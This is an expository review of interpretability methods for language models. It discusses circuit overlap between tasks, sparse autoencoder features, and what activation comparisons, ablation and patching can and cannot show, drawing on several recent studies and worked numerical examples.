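In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Each circuit contained between 16 and 28 MLP blocks. If these had been chosen at random, about three would have appeared in all six circuits, so the small number of MLP blocks in the model can't explain all of the sharing.

The other three components were attention heads. Each circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, so more than 90% of the heads in a typical circuit were missing from at least one other circuit. The finding that components are not specific therefore applies better to MLP blocks than to heads.

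Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where the three heads attended from the last token:

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt | What it attends to in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 76% | 10% | Little |
| Layer 9 | 42% | 39% | Answer labels in multiple-choice tasks |
| Layer 15 | 14% | 74% | Digits, names, or the words "true" and "false", depending on the task |

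The head in layer 4 is an attention sink. A head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and in many heads most of it goes to the first token. The head in layer 15 appears to attend to whatever the task is about. In the addition task, 34 per cent of its attention went to the digits, and in the name task, 47 per cent went to the names.

A shared head like this may not analyse the input the same way in every task. If the prompt contained the train sentence, the head in layer 15 might attend to the clock times when the prompt included the journey question, and to every word when it included the word-count question. The head would contribute to both tasks, but a matched control would show that it is task-specific, because its response to the same sentence would depend on the instruction. The six tasks can't show whether this happens, because each has its own text. Attention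 also shows only where a head reads from, and the researchers left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

### Features that recur across in-context tasks

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features that a model uses whenever it has to work out a rule from its prompt. They gave Gemma-2-2B four such tasks:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence;
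- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words;
- completing rules about invented categories;
- translating a word after a few examples.

The researchers built 50,000 prompts per task from 1,000 families, each with its own template, examples or rule, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They examined three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12. To become a candidate, a feature had to be active at the last token on at least 90 per cent of all prompts. It also had to meet that 90 per cent threshold within at least 90 per cent of the families. This excluded features that respond only to particular words or templates, and left 4 to 78 candidates per task.

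Some candidates appeared in more than one task. In the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, the overlap between copying and trigger words was 0.40: one task had five candidates, the other had nine, and four features were in both. The highest overlap between any two tasks was 0.36 in the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.13 in the ReLU autoencoder. The amount of sharing a researcher finds in the same layer of the same model therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

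Hoang and colleagues tested whether the candidates mattered by removing each task's whole set at the last token. As a control, they removed random sets of other features with similar activity, 20 times for each task. Accuracy started at 100 per cent, and the table shows what remained with the TopK autoencoder.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random features |
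|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The candidates did more damage than the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although the drop was only 4.3 percentage points for copying with the ReLU autoencoder.

These results leave open whether the shared features are involved in working out rules. The selection only required a feature to be active during the task, so a feature that is active on almost any text would also qualify. The random sets are a weaker control than they seem, because their activity can't have exactly matched that of the shared features. Every feature that met the 90 per cent thresholds was already a candidate, so the control features must have missed at least one threshold. Removing each set while the model processes ordinary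 text, or does a task with no rule to work out, would be a more direct test.

None of the candidates appeared among the features that Hoang and colleagues selected for a factual task, naming the country a city is in. This may be because the two selection procedures differ. For the factual task, the researchers looked for features that change the model's answer when their values for one city replace those for another. Swapping a feature with nearly the same activation for Paris and Tokyo would have little effect, so this procedure tends to miss steadily active features, which the other procedure selects.

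Removing a feature did not have a consistent effect on the output, even when the feature was active throughout a task. In copying, for example, the change in the model's predictions varied with the word it had to copy. A feature can therefore support the same operation on many prompts without promoting any particular answer.

### Overlap by activity and by effect

Two tasks may share many active features but few that affect the answer. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of difference when comparing languages in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. They tested Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters on three types of spatial problems in English, Chinese and Arabic. The problems asked how objects are arranged, which way someone is facing after several turns, or where an object ends up after several moves.

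Ranking features by how often they were active showed partial overlap between languages. When An and colleagues instead ranked them by their estimated effect on the answer, the overlap was substantially lower. They conclude that the models reach similar results through different internal pathways in each language. However, estimated effects may vary more between samples of prompts than activation frequencies do, which would lower the overlap even within a language. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the English prompts would show how much of the drop comes from this variation.

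Only 12 to 18 per cent of features overlapped between the three families of problems. This is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves them in different ways, because it largely failed to solve one family. It was right on 26 to 28 per cent of the problems about facing direction, which is close to guessing, so there is little reason to expect its features on those problems to match its features on problems it can solve.

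In an early study that compared only activity, *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) adapted the block design used in brain imaging to Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta. They alternated ten prompts on one topic, such as pathology, with eleven on random other topics, and recorded 259,744 values inside the model for each token it generated. They counted a value as active if it differed significantly between the two kinds of prompt after correcting for the number of tests.

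Each topic had its own set of active values, with the most overlap between medical imaging and pathology. New prompts produced similar sets, and the researchers could use the sets to identify the topic of prompts that had not been used to build them. But the model was continuing text in every case, and the words changed with the topic, so the "task networks" could consist of values that respond to medical or political vocabulary. The statistical test also treated each generated token as a separate observation, although up to ten came from the same prompt, so it probably overstated how many values were active.

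### What to expect of a block, a head, a neuron or a feature

The overlaps below all measure sharing between tasks, but they come from different ways of choosing what to count.

| Study | Unit | Chosen by | Overlap between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Heads | Effect of patching | 0.78 for two similar tasks |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks | Estimated effect | 0.56 or about 0.38 on average, depending on the method |
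| Li and Subramani | Neurons | Estimated effect | At most 0.19, apart from the two sets of science questions |
| Hoang and colleagues | Features | Activity | Up to 0.13, 0.36 or 0.40, depending on the autoencoder |
| An and colleagues | Features | Selectivity for spatial information | 12 to 18 per cent |

An MLP block usually contributes to many tasks, but this is almost no evidence about whether the individual neurons inside it do. Attention heads vary more in how widely they are shared. Mover heads contributed to several tasks in GPT-2, but few heads in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to all six circuits studied. Neurons that matter consistently for one task seldom matter consistently for another, at least when the tasks also use different texts.

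Features are the hardest components to generalise about. In studies of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, selecting features by their effect gave largely task-specific circuits, while selecting them by their activity found several that recurred across tasks. The studies also used different tasks, layers and autoencoders, so the selection method may not be the only reason for the difference. Individual features can still have wide uses when average overlap is low. For example, an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active in both sums and citations.

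All these comparisons changed the text along with the task, so none of the figures gives the probability that a component would pass a matched control. When the sentence stays the same, activations should usually agree more than these overlaps suggest, because components that respond to the sentence itself have the same input. The clock-time feature may well be similarly active under the journey and word-count questions, even if it affects the answer to only one of them.

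## What do ablation and patching add to a comparison of activations?

Researchers can test whether the answer to the journey or word-count question depends on the clock-time feature by ablating the feature (setting its activation to zero or to an average) or by patching in its activation from another prompt. Recording the feature's activation under both questions can't show this.

### Activity and effect

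A component's activations can be the same or different in two conditions, and removing the component can harm the answer equally or unequally in those conditions. All four combinations are possible.

| | Removal has the same effect in both conditions | Removal has different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same activations | The first MLP layer of GPT-2 | The clock-time feature, if the model uses it only for the journey time |
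| Different activations | Features that promote "Yes" when a model is asked about an injected concept | Heads in GPT-2 Medium that steer attention away from a repeated name |

Zhang and Nanda (2023) point out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task. Its activations on the train sentence should be similar under both questions, since information from the instruction can reach it through only one attention layer. A component that has no effect on the output in either task belongs in the same cell as this layer, so the size of the effect matters as well as whether it changes between tasks.

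The clock-time feature would belong in the top right cell if later layers used it for one question but not the other, as may happen with irrelevant motion in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Comparing activations can't distinguish this feature from the first MLP layer.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the "Yes" features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Several of the features that most strongly promote "Yes" respond to exclamations and other emphatic turns in informal text. The injection also activates them, so a researcher who compared only activations could easily have mistaken them for the detector. But resetting the "Yes" features to the values they have without an injection made no meaningful difference to how often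 the model reported an injected thought.

The bottom right cell holds the inhibition heads from the name task, which behave differently in the colour task and are not part of that task's circuit. The two tasks use different texts, though, so a matched control might give a different result.

When a feature's activation differs between two tasks, a difference in the effect of removing it is hard to interpret. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the correct answer in both tasks. If the activation is 8 in one task and 2 in the other, setting it to zero lowers the log-odds by 4 in the first and by 1 in the second, although the feature works the same way in both. Lowering the activation by one unit instead would reduce the log-odds by 0.5 in each task, showing that the sensitivity is equal.

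### What patching between matched prompts can't find

Let F(a) be the log-odds of the correct journey time when a component has activation a and the earlier parts of the model are as they were in the journey run. If the activation is a₁ under the journey question and a₂ under the word-count question, then

effect of patching = F(a₂) − F(a₁)

effect of setting to zero = F(0) − F(a₁)

When a₁ and a₂ are equal, patching has no effect, however strongly the answer depends on the component. If the clock-time feature has an activation of 8 under both questions and each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the correct answer, patching changes nothing, but setting the feature to zero lowers the log-odds by 4, which divides the odds of a correct answer by about 55. Patching between these two prompts therefore can't distinguish a component that both tasks depend on from one that neither task uses.

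The same reasoning applies to activations that are close but not equal. Let the two activations be a₁ = m + d and a₂ = m − d, where m is their mean and d is half their difference. Replacing a₁ with a₂ by patching changes the activation by 2d, whereas setting a₁ to zero removes m + d. If the activations are 8 and 6, patching changes the feature by 2 and ablation changes it by 8.

Replacing the activation with an average can fail in the same way. If the researcher averages over prompts that all contain clock times, the clock-time feature's average will be about 8, and inserting it will do nothing. The average has to come from text in which clock times are rare.

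Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the problem using the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any components that detect a political leader or prepare the model to output a country, because they do the same thing in both prompts.

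The metric used to measure the effect of ablation or patching can also hide a component's role. Researchers often use the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. Zhang and Nanda recommend it partly because it is unaffected by a head that raises the scores of all names equally. This is useful for studying how a model chooses between two names, but such a head may still be necessary for the model to answer with a name at all.

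Ablation avoids the blind spot but is less selective. Removing a component can damage an answer because the component helps the model recognise English, follow grammar or handle numbers, and the damage alone doesn't show which. Patching between matched prompts is a better test of whether a difference in activations affects the answer. In the invented comparison, the journey prompt and the word-count prompt each had four features the other lacked. A researcher could set all eight features to their word-count values while the model does the journey task. If the answer didn't change, those differences would probably not be the reason the model gives a journey time.

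### Choosing the contrasting prompt

The activations for a patch come from a second prompt, which early studies sometimes created by adding random noise to the word vectors of the first. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing words, for instance "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL completed facts about such subjects, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with word replacement.

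Noise also disturbed how other components worked. In the name task, the heads that copy the correct name normally gave it 58 per cent of their attention, but with noise added they gave it 26 per cent and the other name 21 per cent. Replacing a word to make another valid sentence only swapped the roles of the two names, and the heads kept working normally. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended word replacement wherever possible, though they had tested only models with up to six billion parameters.

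Their results also depended on which words they replaced. They missed most of the three main copying heads when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with almost every method when they changed its first mention and the other name to random names. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the two changes trace different information. The first only switches which of the two names is the right answer, whereas the second replaces the names but keeps their positions, so it picks out the components that handle the names.

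Heimersheim and Nanda generalized this, advising researchers to keep track of what each contrast changes and what it leaves unchanged. The table lists both for patches into the journey task.

| Prompt that supplies the activations | Components that can show an effect |
|---|---|
| How many words does this contain? The train left at 9:40 and arrived at 11:15. | Those that respond to the question |
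| How long did the journey take? The train left at 8:10 and arrived at 11:15. | Those that carry the departure time or the length of the journey |
| How long did the journey take? The train left at dawn and arrived at dusk. | Those that respond to clock times, including any that respond to all of them equally |

If the clock-time feature is equally active on every clock time, only the last contrast can reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts to explore, because these help identify what each component tracks, and broad contrasts to confirm a whole circuit.

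The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Putting control activations into the task run (noising) tests what the model needs for the task. Putting task activations into the control run (denoising) tests what is enough to produce the task's answer. If the answer requires both components A and B, noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one doesn't produce it. If either component is enough, denoising either one produces the answer, but noising only one doesn't disrupt it.

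A matched control changes what denoising can find. To answer the journey question, the model needs the clock times and some representation of the task. A control without clock times or the journey question lacks both, so restoring only one would not produce the answer. The matched word-count prompt already contains the clock times, so inserting the task representation could be enough to make the model answer "ninety-five minutes".

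### Four kinds of evidence about attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether such an insertion works for individual attention heads. The study covers three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of computation: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. It treats four kinds of evidence separately:

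- A head is necessary if setting it to zero lowers the log-probability of the correct answer.
- Task information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the head's activations.
- Same-prompt repair means that restoring the head's original activations undoes the damage from removing it.
- Cross-prompt transfer means that moving the activations into a prompt for another computation makes the model do the original one.

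For each model and prompt family, Quirke looked for heads whose removal did more damage to that family than to any other, including a set of factual questions. In 13 of 18 cases, the five best heads formed a clearly selective set. Classifiers could identify a prompt's family from these heads with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so we can learn little from this accuracy about the selected heads in particular.

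Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case for transfer. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. For the leading head, Quirke calculated

repair = (damage − damage left after restoring) / damage

Restoring the head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% on the answer. The model therefore needed this head while processing the question, when it would have to recognise the operation.

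Quirke then took the head's activations from a question that required adding hours to a time and put them into a matched question that required subtracting hours. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. Without a control, this would look like evidence that the head carries addition.

In the control, the two prompts required the same operation but differed in other ways. Patching raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338, making the answer about 3.8 times as likely. This effect was slightly larger than when the prompts required different operations. Answers with the wrong format also became more likely, so Quirke concludes that the head carried general information about the source prompt.

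That conclusion fits the head's position in the first layer, where a head can read only the word vectors and their positions. It could pass on a word such as "after", but not the result of any earlier processing of the question. Later heads are better candidates for carrying an operation, but some of them also failed the test.

| Model and family | Layer | Damage repaired | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
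|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | First | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | First | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Ninth | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | Seventh | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Twenty-sixth | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | Ninth | 0.95 | +0.126 |

The comparison head in Mistral was the only other head in the table that noticeably raised the source answer. It raised that answer by 0.236 relative to the correct one, but the increase was 0.279 in a control where both prompts used the same relation.

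Quirke checked that the method could detect a transferable state by trying it where one was known to exist. The test added a direction, built from worked examples, to Qwen's residual stream. This raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task unclear, but it never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

An intervention overrode an explicit request in a very small model trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model had formed a compact representation of the operation, and intervening on it raised the switching rate from 4 to 94 per cent. The best random intervention of the same size reached 33 per cent. In the other two runs, no such representation was strong enough to test. Both positive results concern the residual stream, so they don't show that the method would detect an operation carried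 by an attention head in a large model.

Quirke also tried to switch the first operation in expressions such as (a + b) × c, using a direction in Qwen's residual stream from which a classifier could easily read the operation. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, though the true success rate for each could still be as high as 11 per cent.

The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. Each family had only 25 prompts from fixed templates, and the results for heads have no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent. MLP layers or groups of heads may carry them.

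Patching may also fail to transfer the operation even when the head does represent it. The other heads still carry the target prompt's request to subtract, and changing one signal may not override the rest. Failure to transfer is therefore stronger evidence against a head being a switch than against it being task-specific.

### When the control is more active than the task

Researchers looking for the components behind a behaviour often select those that are more active during it. That method would have missed the most important features that Macar and colleagues found in their experiment on injected concepts. The two conditions were well matched because they used the same prompt and differed only in the injected vector. Gemma never reported an injection when there was none.

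Macar and colleagues found a group of features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No". Many are most active when no vector has been injected, and become less active as the injected vector gets stronger. They proposed that the model answers "No" by default, and that an injection has to suppress the gates before the model can report it.

To test this, they took runs with an injection and changed up to 200 of these features, using

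change to the MLP output = (T − F) × feature direction

where F is the feature's current activation and T is the target. For what the paper calls ablation, T is the activation without an injection, not zero. If a gate had an activation of 5,000 without an injection and 2,000 with one, this "ablation" would raise it by 3,000. Setting it to zero would lower it by 2,000 and push the answer further from "No".

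The paper reports that ablating the gates cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. This is noising, in the terms used above, because it puts control activations into the task run. It shows that detection depends on the gates becoming less active. The researchers also did the reverse, giving the gates their lower activations from the task run in runs without an injection. The model then reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time, so the lower activations were enough to produce some false reports, but not the full effect.

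Macar and colleagues chose these features because they promote "No", so raising them could be expected to produce more "No" answers. But the corresponding test on features that promote "Yes" had no effect, so a feature's direct influence on the answer did not guarantee the result. Raising the gates also left much of the model's access to the concept intact. When the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the concept 46.2 per cent of the time, down from 57.7 per cent.

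The gates may also not be specific to injected thoughts. In ordinary text, the leading gate is active just before emphatic refusals and negative answers. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question with and without the injection would show whether the gates are specific to this task or involved in negative answers generally. Either way, the gates matter despite their high activity in the control condition, because the behaviour depends on their being less active during the task.

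### When other components compensate

Removing a component can do little damage because others make up for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a component contributes C and the rest of the model replaces a share r of it, the measured effect is

(1 − r)C

Compensation can therefore make a component's role look task-specific when it isn't. Suppose the clock-time feature normally adds 4 to the correct answer's score in each of two tasks. If the model makes up for 70 per cent of this when the feature is ablated in the first task, and none of it in the second, the score will fall by 1.2 in the first and 4 in the second.

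How much components overlap or compensate for one another varies greatly between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads in each model that most clearly continued repeated text, which reduced the capability by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 Large, where this test alone would have made the five heads look almost irrelevant to copying.

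Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components commonly thought to switch on as backups when others fail were active all along, counteracting the component that was removed. They studied how four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separates the two answers.

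They varied this signal gradually with a number λ, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the signal's effect on that contribution. If own is 2 and γ is −3, the component contributes −1 in the normal model and 2 when the signal is neutral. If the removed signal had contributed 5, this component would make up 3 of that loss simply because the signal no longer lowers its contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

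Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well, which would be unlikely if components switched on suddenly. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false. Their main experiments cover only one kind of task.

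*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten Pythia-410M heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another. As the heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, but heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, and almost no suppression remained after the tenth removal.

A counterweight, a component that lowers the score of the correct answer, makes activations harder to compare because it can be equally active in two tasks and lower the score in both. Ablating it alone would improve the answer, and its usefulness appears only after a researcher has removed something else.

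Removing components together can also reveal a function that they share. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B that are active when the model discusses minds, its own nature or wonder. Pushing the activations away from any one of these features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but pushing them away from all three at the same setting filled these texts with placeholders instead of ingredients or tools.

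The joint push was almost twice as strong, which could have explained the damage, so the researchers also pushed along random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. An automatic check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs after the joint push and 6 of 2,400 after the random pushes. Testing the features separately at the original setting would have wrongly suggested that they were irrelevant to recipes.

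### When only one task fails

It can be misleading to name a component after a task just because removing the component damages that task and leaves the others intact. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this in a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked after each removal whether it could still start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

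Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For some of the remaining transistors, removal stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. If only Donkey Kong carried a digit while starting up, for example, breaking the circuit for carrying would stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that used the same operation would fail too. Jonas and Kording note that their experiment might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

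In language models, whether the damage appears confined to one task can depend on how researchers measure it. Removing one attention head in Qwen lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.258 on Quirke's arithmetic prompts and by no more than 0.088 in any other prompt family. But it turned 9.2 per cent of the arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 10 per cent in the other families, so the head looks specific to arithmetic only when the effect is measured by log-probability.

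Suppose that ablating the clock-time feature spoils the journey time but not the word count. The feature could represent clock times or journey times, and two more prompts would help to tell which. One is "Which of the times is later?", which uses the clock times without asking for a duration. The other puts "How long did the journey take?" before "The train took an hour to York and half an hour to Leeds", which gives durations but no clock times. If ablation spoils the answer to the first but not the second, "clock time" is the better name for the feature, even though the word count didn't depend on it.
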